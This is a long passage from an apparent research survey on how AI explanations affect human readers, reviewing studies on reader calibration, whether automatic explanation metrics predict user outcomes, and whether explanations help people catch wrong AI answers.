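Supporting rationales hardly changed the overall average rating, because they raised ratings of incorrect answers and lowered ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. The language models they tested instead rated correct answers higher.

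Every kind of rationale brought the ratings of correct and incorrect answers closer together, even when people saw both sides. This suggests people distinguished the answers less well, although the averages don't show how widely individual ratings varied. Some of the narrowing may come from comparing two studies with different participants. A new control group that rated the same answers without rationales would show whether it does.

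### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

A model's explanation often leaves out information the model has about its own reliability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information readers miss. They used the probability a model assigned to its own answer as its confidence. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not this probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study used multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions with a version of GPT-4o.

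The researchers compared the models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers, using calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so well-calibrated answers given 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50 percent with guessing. The models' own confidence scored 75 to 78 percent on discrimination, while readers of their ordinary explanations scored only 59 to 60 percent. Readers were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

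The overconfidence may be partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 percent of them. People used to more accurate chatbots would expect higher accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain the gap in discrimination, which depends only on whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones.

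In a further experiment, the models wrote long and short explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Some responses gave only the phrase and the answer. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected only the responses whose phrase matched the model's actual confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination were both better than with ordinary explanations.

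Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right only 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. Researchers who measured only decisions would have concluded that honest wording made no difference. Outside the experiment, a reader who knows that an answer is doubtful can look it up or ask an expert. The practical value of better beliefs depends on whether people would do so, which Steyvers and colleagues did not test.

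### An ideal user of the same information

Comparing a reader's beliefs with those of an ideal user can show how much more the reader could have learned from an explanation. A Brier score, even a good one, doesn't show this. Hullman, Guo and their colleagues use the same comparison for decisions.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Twenty of its explanations contradict themselves, and 8 of those come with right answers. Of the other 80 explanations, 72 come with right answers. An ideal user would assign a probability of 0.4 to answers with a contradictory explanation and 0.9 to the rest, for an average penalty of 0.12. Someone who knew only that the AI is right 80 percent of the time would assign 0.8 to every answer and get an average penalty of 0.16. The explanations can therefore reduce the average penalty by at most 0.04. The readers who moved from 0.6 to 0.8 also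 get 0.16, so they have used nothing in the explanations that distinguishes one answer from another.

The comparison also helps researchers find the cause of a poor result. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four causes. A reader may start with the wrong idea of how accurate the AI is, overlook the contradiction, change their belief by the wrong amount, or have the right belief but give an answer that doesn't fit it. Someone who notices every contradiction but then lowers their belief to 0.1 instead of 0.4 gets an average penalty of about 0.14. Highlighting contradictions would not help this person, who already sees them but overreacts.

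Guo and colleagues applied the ideal-user benchmark to two earlier experiments on decisions. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and did poorly alone, so explanations could have helped a lot. Highlights from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points, and similar examples raised it by 8. Highlights on random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit probably didn't depend on which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and none raised accuracy by more than about 1 point. Researchers could have predicted this failure by first testing people without explanations.

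The benchmark works only if participants have enough information to reach the ideal answer. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that reported flaws in people's decisions with AI, and only 10 gave participants that information in at least one condition. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people don't know how reliable an AI is, there is no single correct way to update a belief, so a reader who distrusts the AI and ignores it may be behaving reasonably.

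People may not use the information they are given. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. At the end of the experiment, those participants estimated its accuracy at 68 percent on average, compared with 67 percent among those who weren't told. The two groups' beliefs also changed in much the same way during the experiment.

An ideal user with unlimited ability would solve every entrance-exam question unaided, however hard, so this user's score is a poor guide to how well a high-school graduate could do. Guo and colleagues face a similar problem with complex inputs such as X-rays, where a computer can memorize every case and make the benchmark look perfect. They group similar cases and calculate how often each answer is right within a group. This gives a usable number, but it depends partly on how they form the groups.

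### Noisy answers

Researchers can compare groups even if few people know whether they are 70 or 75 percent sure, as long as their errors are random. If people's answers vary around their true beliefs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average Brier penalty rises by 0.1² = 0.01 in every group. The difference between the groups stays the same, though researchers need more participants to detect it.

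Misunderstandings are a larger source of error. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people moved away from the AI's position in 19.3 percent of cases. They had misread which side the AI was on in 9.8 percent of all cases, and when the researchers instead used the position people thought the AI had taken, the 19.3 percent fell to 12.2 percent. The misreadings were about equally common for every style of response, so they don't explain the differences between styles. In Kovach and colleagues' study, which used one-line verdicts, only about 2 percent of belief changes went against the AI, so the slider itself can give fairly orderly results when the message is simple.

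The way researchers ask about beliefs also affects the answers. Danry and colleagues started the second slider at each participant's first rating, so the easiest response was to leave it there, which may have hidden small changes. Other participants may move the slider because they think the researchers expect it. Researchers can measure how much ratings change for such reasons by having a control group answer twice without reading an explanation.

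Paying people by a proper scoring rule should encourage honest and careful answers, but many participants will not understand the mathematics. Kovach and colleagues paid by a version of the Brier score and left out the details because earlier research had found that explaining such a rule can make people's reports less truthful. They told participants only that honest answers gave the best chance of a bonus. The incentive to answer honestly therefore depends on participants believing the researchers.

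### Questions without an agreed answer

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and many questions people ask an AI don't have one. In Palta and colleagues' study, the answers counted as correct were only the most plausible ones. A dropped glass usually breaks, but it may bounce if it lands on a trampoline. Someone who reads an argument about trampolines and lowers their rating of a break from "very likely" to "likely" has not clearly made a mistake. But the rationales contained no new evidence about the situation, so a reader who had already thought of such exceptions would have had no reason to change the rating.

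When a question has no answer to score beliefs against, researchers can often find a part of it that does. It is hard to score a reader's belief that a treatment plan is good, for example, but researchers can check a belief that two drugs in the plan are safe together. They can score beliefs about a forecast once the outcome is known. Neither approach works for some of the forum opinions in Wu and colleagues' experiment, such as whether a policy is fair. Belief shift still measures how far people moved toward the AI's view on those questions, but the researchers have no grounds for calling that movement an improvement.

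## Whether text scores predict what happens to readers

The four views disagree first about whether text scores predict which explanations help readers most. This matters in practice because text scores cost far less than studies with readers. If the explanations with the best text scores also helped readers most, a company could skip those studies.

Researchers need more than a correlation to show that text scores predict what happens to readers. Explanations of easy cases may get high scores, and readers also do well on easy cases, so scores and reader performance could rise together even if the explanations made no difference. Researchers therefore have to compare explanations of the same cases or adjust for difficulty. The relationship must also hold for new readers and new tasks, because a company would use the score where it has no reader data. Raising the score must also improve reader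 outcomes, since developers will select explanations that score well and train models to produce them.

A text score might predict how people rate an explanation without predicting how well they do with it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations, correct or not, raise users' satisfaction.

### Plates of food

An early experiment showed how far ratings and performance can diverge. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question correctly 75 percent of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of meals it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

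In the study, 183 people did a proxy task, a simpler stand-in for the real one. They saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. Another 102 people did the real task, judging the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with both kinds of explanation, and the others had no explanations or no AI.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
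| Proxy task: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar meals. Palod and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their exam-problem study. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both of their own experiments and got the same main results.

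They suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a real decision can skim it. A further study fits this idea. In it, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which also makes people pay attention, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as most people in the proxy task had.

The evidence against the proxy task is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The two tasks agreed on overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either task. They disagreed only on the AI's wrong answers, where the proxy task did not show the difference that the other task did. Unlike Hase and Bansal's test, the proxy task also did not balance the AI's right and wrong answers. The AI was right on 75 percent of the meals, so someone who always gave the true answer would have matched it 75 percent of the time, more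 than the 64 percent people achieved.

None of these measures was a text score. But many researchers check text scores against people's ratings, and the experiment shows that a score could agree with those ratings and still be higher for the worse explanation.

### Seven scores for counterfactual explanations

Some text scores do not even predict ratings. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested seven such scores in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. For example, the model would have classified a mushroom as edible if it had not smelled of fish. The scores included how many features the explanation changes, how far the changed case is from the original, and how closely it resembles real cases in the training data.

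Liedeker and colleagues used 85 explanations from models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 of them on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, so every explanation had about 24 raters. The researchers averaged the five ratings and compared the result with each text score.

Six of the seven scores had correlations smaller than 0.1 with the average rating. The seventh, the trust score, measures how much closer the changed case is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings.

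The near-zero figures partly hide opposite patterns for mushrooms and obesity. For mushrooms, four of the scores had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with some of the ratings. For obesity, three scores had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52, and for heart disease no correlation was significant. One score, the diversity of the changed features, correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. A developer who had validated this score on mushrooms would have chosen the wrong explanations for obesity.

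It is less clear which explanations participants liked. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that participants preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms. But on their rating scale 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it. If they did not reverse it, the negative correlations mean participants preferred more changes. The correlations are the same size either way.

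Liedeker and colleagues tried to predict the ratings from combinations of the scores, which could help if each score captured a different part of what people value. They tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each model on explanations it had not been fitted to. On average, every kind of model predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean rating would have. The best result they highlight, for satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, used three scores and explained 33 percent of the variation. Adding more scores made the predictions worse.

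The researchers take this as a sign that the scores add little to one another. Another reason is that each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations. A model with seven inputs can fit the quirks of so few cases and then fail on new ones, and the best of 127 attempts will look good partly by luck. The researchers estimated that they would have needed about 89 explanations per dataset to reliably detect a combination that explained 15 percent of the variation. The study makes it unlikely that these scores could replace people's ratings, but some may still carry a little information. It did not test whether the scores predict performance.

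### Scores and performance

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen (2021) had people classify images with the help of an AI and highlights. The automatic scores for the highlights correlated poorly with the combined accuracy of the people and the AI.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied fraud detection under more realistic conditions, collecting 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The explanations were based on Shapley values, which divide a model's output among the input features according to what each one adds. The study compared eight versions, which differ in how they define a feature's absence, and displayed them all in the same way.

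The version with the best average result on a deletion test was also the version people found least clear. After adjusting for the difficulty of the case, none of the standard scores was positively associated with clarity or with people's confidence in their decisions. Three of the versions raised the odds of higher confidence by about half, but none measurably improved accuracy, so there was no measurable difference in accuracy for the scores to predict. The margins of error still allow for modest effects.

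*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best early evidence on rationales. People answered a question, read a rationale from one of three language models, and answered again. A rationale counted as useful if the answer went from wrong to right, not useful if the final answer was wrong, and unclear if both answers were right. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, 18 percent of rationales were useful, 35 percent were not, and 47 percent were unclear.

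The 18 percent figure understates how well the rationales corrected wrong answers, because a rationale can only correct a reader who starts out wrong. At most 53 percent of the questions began with a wrong answer, so the rationales corrected at least a third of those.

Neither a rationale's similarity to a human-written one nor the correctness of the model's answer could identify the useful rationales. Their associations with usefulness were 0.04 and 0.035, on a scale from 0 to 1. T5-Large, the most accurate of the three models, produced the fewest useful rationales and the most that were not useful.

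Joshi and colleagues did better with a score based on new questions. They had noticed that useful rationales also helped people answer related questions, such as one with the same reasoning but a different subject. So they gave a rationale to another language model and checked whether it could answer such questions. Unlike most text scores, this one uses a stand-in for the reader. Its association with usefulness was 0.23. When they trained T5-Large to raise the score, the share of useful rationales grew from 15 to 17 percent and the share that were not useful fell from 44 to 40 percent. The models are very old now and the gains small, but usefulness did improve when the score was the training target.

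### Tasks that people need help with

Even a score that worked on research datasets might not work in practice. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, examined 53 datasets used to study explanations of text. One popular dataset contains questions such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal, which people can easily answer without AI. Another has a model check health claims using a professional fact-checker's report on the same claim, but no such report would exist for a new claim. Only 17 datasets had a real application, realistic inputs and questions that people find hard or slow to answer. Only four of those also involved serious risks and had no quality problems.

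Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used one of the four for an experiment. People with legal or administrative training had seven minutes to decide whether a statement agreed with a confidentiality contract. They could see a model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw either highlights or the training examples that had most influenced the model. On F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100, people who saw no explanation scored 10.7 points below the AI working alone. Those who saw highlights scored 9.6 points below it, and those who saw training examples scored 10.0 below. The differences between the three groups are too small to show that the explanations helped.

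In a follow-up, every AI answer was wrong, and participants knew this was likely. Several still said the highlights had helped them find the relevant passage. The model had apparently found the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so a highlight can be accurate without helping the reader notice a mistake.

In the follow-up, one of the researchers also rechecked 29 of the cases and changed the official answer in 11, which raised participants' F1 from 34.9 to 79.4. The check favored the participants, because the researcher changed an answer only when agreeing with their reasoning. Still, errors in the answer key are most likely in questions that a good model gets "wrong", and a faulty key may make a text score look worse than it is.

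### Changing only the correctness

Most of these studies compared methods that differ in many ways, including length and appearance. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only how correct the explanation was. They showed 200 people wavy line graphs, each containing one peak or valley that a simulated AI used to classify the graph. The line also had random bumps of about the same size, so people had to rely on a highlight to find the right one. The highlight fully covered that feature for some participants and was shifted sideways for others, so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it was in the right place.

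After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers to 20 new ones. They were right 69.0 percent of the time when the highlights were fully correct, 62.5 percent when the highlights were 85 percent correct, 54.4 percent at 70 percent, and 52.5 percent at 55 percent. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

This is the strongest evidence here for text scores, because a large loss of correctness clearly made readers worse at predicting the AI. It also helps explain why other studies find little effect, since the methods they compare often have similar scores. Baer and colleagues could not tell whether the drop from 100 to 85 percent correctness mattered. At 70 percent, people were already so close to guessing that their accuracy could hardly fall further. This may explain the threshold the paper describes, below which further errors make no difference.

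Many people who saw correct highlights still stayed near 50 percent accuracy, and only 14 of 51 could say what feature the AI used. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. If that holds elsewhere, ratings are least informative for explanations with errors, which most need checking.

The experiment had two advantages that real evaluations lack. Baer and colleagues knew the correct explanation because they had built the task around it, while a deletion test on a real model only estimates it. The participants also had no prior knowledge to rely on, whereas a doctor might notice a badly placed highlight on a scan and ignore it.

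### Convincing stories about loans

An explanation can also improve one reader outcome and leave another unchanged. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn charts of Shapley values into short stories about why a model had made a prediction. Laypeople found the stories convincing in 93 percent of cases. In a separate survey, 68 people played bank employees and answered questions about a model that judged loan applicants. They used charts for some applicants and stories for others.

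| | Story | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best summary of the model's reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predicted the effect of a change in the applicant's details | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Chose the statement that matched the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Made the same loan decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The stories greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasons, but people agreed with its decisions exactly as often as before. Someone who understands a model may have good grounds to disagree with it, so unchanged agreement is not necessarily a failure. Martens and colleagues did not check the decisions against whether applicants repaid their loans, so we cannot tell from the survey whether people decided better. Most participants said the stories were faster to use, but they took about 11 percent longer to answer with them, a difference that may be due to chance.

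In one of the paper's example stories, the applicant lives in "their own house", but in the data the applicant rents. A simple text check would have caught this mismatch, which readers might miss.

Faithfulness can diverge from readers' opinions in the same way. Sun's doctoral thesis compares two ways to make a model explain why it is unsure about a factual claim. One kept the explanation closer to the passages behind the model's uncertainty and scored higher on faithfulness, but people rated the other as more helpful. In the FaithMATE experiments, training on some faithfulness scores made the reasoning traces visibly more consistent with the answers, while training on others made little noticeable difference. Sun concludes that faithfulness scores and plausibility need not improve together. In another of the thesis's experiments, though, a method that made rationales more faithful also slightly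 raised people's ratings.

### What text scores can still do

Supporters of text scores can reply that most of this evidence doesn't address what they wanted to measure, which is whether an explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg rejected readers' performance as a test of that from the start. A rationale can help readers and still deserve a low score, as one that Joshi and colleagues classed as useful shows. Asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a model wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. Readers switched to the correct answer, yes, although the movement actually began around 1920.

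This reply works for faithfulness scores, as long as nobody uses them to claim that an explanation helps people. It doesn't work for scores based on overlap with human-written explanations, because those measure plausibility.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping such scores for debugging, where the developer is the only reader. If a deletion test shows that a loan model's highlights have nothing to do with its answers, the developer can fix the highlights before anyone relies on them. Auditors can use tests of the model to catch false reasons like the one the bank gave for refusing a loan. Checks against the input can catch plain errors like the one about the rented house.

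Text scores can also save money on studies with readers. The results of Baer and colleagues suggest that a highlight with much of its area in the wrong place is unlikely to help people who depend on it, so a developer could drop such explanations without testing them. Choosing among the rest still requires tests with readers, because no score tested so far reliably predicts which of two reasonably accurate explanations will help people more.

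## Whether explanations help readers spot wrong answers

When an AI is more accurate than its readers, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results, even if they never catch a mistake. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In one study, people estimated house prices with an average error of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with an AI that gave explanations. The AI alone had an average error of $200,000, so it was more accurate than the people using it.

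Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a one- or two-sentence argument for the LSAT answers. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

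On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when the display also highlighted the words behind the answer. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than both the AI and people working alone. But no explanation was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence.

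On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8. If highlights raise accuracy by 1 point on the 42, they have to lower it by just over 5 points on the 8 to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

Two redesigned explanations did not solve the problem. One showed the evidence for the AI's two most likely answers, and the other did so only when the AI was unsure. The second made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have suspected a mistake without knowing the right answer. Phrases that a researcher highlighted by hand did no better than automatic highlights, although more people said the AI had helped them.

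Book reviews were a partial exception. Highlights supporting the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by about 5 points on the reviews it got wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so participants may have noticed some obvious errors by the AI and become more careful.

### Averages across many studies

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks, they usually express each result as a standardized mean difference:

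effect = (average score with the explanation − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.1 is a gain of 1 point.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes only 11 comparisons between an AI's answer with an explanation and its answer alone, and it counts displays of the AI's confidence as explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) uses data from 7,706 people for the same kind of comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments on people working with AI, with and without explanations.

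| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI's answer with explanation, against answer alone | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | AI's answer with explanation, against answer alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI's answer with explanation, against no AI | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag | AI's answer with explanation, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
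| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

AI help clearly improves people's accuracy, but almost all of the improvement comes from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. Even the small benefit of explanations in Haag's analysis may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that dropped many participants from the analysis, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk.

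The −0.23 from Vaccaro and colleagues means that a person with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, not that explanations do harm. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

These averages don't directly measure whether explanations help people catch mistakes. They mostly measure overall performance, so opposite changes like those in Bansal and colleagues' experiment would cancel out. Individual experiments can also differ greatly from the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74.

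### Two experiments with different results

Most of the studies in these analyses used highlights, similar examples or lists of important features. Two experiments from 2026 tested rationales written by language models and reached different conclusions.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student had passed a class or whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Three groups also read a rationale, which was neutral, persuasive or deliberately extreme. The prompt for the extreme rationales called for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

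In one case, a 28-year-old executive worked 28 hours a week and had made about $32,000 from investments. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. Its neutral rationale was that executives often receive bonuses and stock options, which could make up for her short hours. The extreme version described her as wielding her college degree "like a sword of triumph".

The rationales had no significant effect on accuracy (F = 0.91, p = 0.44). F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and chance alone usually produces a value near 1. How often people followed the AI did differ between groups (F = 3.15, p = 0.03). Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive rationales would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately, but only the neutral rationales significantly increased reliance compared with showing the AI's prediction alone.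 The increase was smaller with the extreme rationales, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. If this result is real, the rationales made people worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs a separate test.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit on LSAT questions. Eighty science and engineering students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw only the model's answers. The others also saw its explanations, arguments written by a person, or the probability the model gave each option.

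| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanations by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Arguments written by a person | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Greater willingness to agree with the AI cannot explain both changes. They were the only group to score above the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent, while students who saw only its answers scored lower than they would have by copying every one. Readers of the explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

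The experiment did not include students working without AI, so we can't tell how many of these questions students could have answered alone. The evidence on corrected mistakes is also less secure than the evidence on accuracy. The paper gives the same test statistic for both, although the underlying scores differ, so one is probably a copying error.

### Visual puzzles

The benefit did not appear in the same researchers' studies of visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing picture in a pattern. They gave 100 students ten puzzles each, again with an AI that was right on six. Students were right 24.6 percent of the time alone and 53.5 to 60.5 percent with the AI's help, but nothing added to the AI's answer significantly raised their accuracy. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2 percent of its mistakes, while those who saw another model's probabilities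 corrected 37.5 percent. This difference may be due to chance, and the two groups may have seen different puzzles, because the researchers chose puzzles separately for each kind of help.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the AI's answer had counted whenever its top probability was more than 10 points above the next, and the student's answer had counted otherwise. This rule would have raised accuracy from the students' 60.5 percent to 69.5 percent, mostly by accepting more right answers, since it corrected slightly fewer mistakes than the students did.

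In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, revised their answer after seeing the AI's, and revised it again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer, but did not improve further after the explanation (48.8 percent). Their average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

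### Bad reasons for right answers

A reader might take a mistake in the reasoning as a warning that the answer is wrong. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this process using factual questions. Each of 68 people read three correct rationales and three with deliberate errors. They accepted the AI's answer 94 percent of the time after a correct rationale and 86 percent after a flawed one.

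The study's example asks whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI correctly says no in both versions. The flawed rationale places Miami in California, then concludes that it is not on the West Coast because it lies on the Atlantic. A reader who rejects this answer has noticed a real error in the reasoning but made the wrong decision. If the other questions followed the same pattern, the fall from 94 to 86 percent means that people rejected more right answers, which does not show that they would catch more wrong ones.

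The AI's tone mattered at least as much as its reasoning. The researchers added a sentence to some rationales expressing the AI's certainty or uncertainty about its thinking. People accepted 96 percent of answers when the AI sounded certain, 91 percent when it said nothing about certainty, and 84 percent when it sounded uncertain. The researchers assigned these sentences regardless of whether the rationale was sound, so the tone carried no information about the rationale's quality.

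Participants described using rationales to check answers. One wrote that they would not trust an answer if they saw something wrong in one of the steps. Yet people accepted most answers with flawed rationales, perhaps because many already knew the answer. Sun and colleagues write that flawed rationales reduced trust compared with showing no rationale, but every group in the study saw rationales.

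### Reasons that readers can check

Several differences between the experiments might explain why ChatGPT-5's explanations helped and others did not. The table compares the experiments that had a group without explanations.

| Experiment | AI right | Feedback after each answer | People per group | Effect of explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews | 84% | Yes | About 100 | Not significant |
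| Bansal and colleagues, LSAT | 65% | Yes | 100 | Not significant |
| Marusich and colleagues | About 67–76% | Yes | 80 | Not significant |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | 60% | None reported | 20 | Not significant |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 60% | None reported | 20 | +24 points |

An explanation may help when readers can check its steps. An LSAT question contains a short passage, so readers can check an explanation of why an option does or doesn't follow against the text. Readers of GPT-4o's rationale about the executive can confirm in the table that she works 28 hours a week, but not that her bonuses make up for it. The visual puzzles fall between these two cases, because readers can compare a verbal explanation with the pictures, but only after translating the words into shapes.

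This account fits the 2026 results but not the earlier LSAT experiment, in which the explanations did not help. Readers in that experiment may not have tried to check the explanations. Among people who said they used the explanations, 17 percent of those judging reviews said they used them to check the AI's decisions, compared with 2 percent of those answering LSAT questions. Checking a logical argument takes more effort than glancing at a highlighted phrase. Experiments that make checking easier or harder test this idea more directly.

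The content of the explanations may matter more. Cohen and colleagues took their human-written arguments from Bansal and colleagues, who had written a supporting argument for every wrong option. When the AI was wrong, students in that group therefore read an argument for the wrong answer. For the ChatGPT-5 explanations, the researchers asked the model to comment on each of the four options. Readers could compare its comments on its chosen answer with its comments on the others, somewhat like readers of the two-sided explanations in the exam-problem study.

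The researchers assigned students to groups at random and used the same questions, so the gap between 72.5 and 55.5 percent is probably due to the explanations rather than to differences between the students or the tasks. The experiment can't show which feature of the explanations caused the gap, because ChatGPT-5's comments covered every option and also differed from the human arguments in authorship, wording and content. Bansal and colleagues found that arguments for the two most likely answers did not significantly help, which is evidence against coverage being the whole cause. A direct test of coverage would show one group only ChatGPT-5's comment on its chosen option and another group its comments on all four.

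### How often the AI is wrong

A high error rate may help make explanations useful, because people who often see an AI fail may read its explanations more critically, but it is not enough on its own. ChatGPT-5 was wrong on 40 percent of the LSAT questions, compared with roughly 24 to 33 percent for GPT-4o's predictions and 16 percent for the AI that judged reviews. But the AI was also wrong on 40 percent of the visual puzzles, where explanations added nothing.

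The error rate also determines whether involving a person is worthwhile at all. Readers of ChatGPT-5's explanations agreed with 89.2 percent of its right answers and corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong ones. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and these rates stay the same, the readers beat the AI when:

0.892*a* + 0.475(1 − *a*) > *a*

This holds only if the AI is right less than about 81 percent of the time. Above that level, readers lose more by rejecting right answers than they gain by correcting wrong ones. In practice, the rates at which readers reject right answers and correct wrong ones would probably change with a more accurate AI.

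### What readers already know

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did better than either did alone when the people were stronger than the AI (an effect of 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). They describe one experiment in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone.

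Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. That would fit the result for book reviews, where most people could recognize the AI's mistakes without help. It may also help explain the result for visual puzzles, which students working alone mostly got wrong. However, these tasks differ in more than how skilled people were at them. There were also hints of the opposite pattern in the exam-problem study, where explanations seemed to help people who could not solve a problem and hinder those who could.

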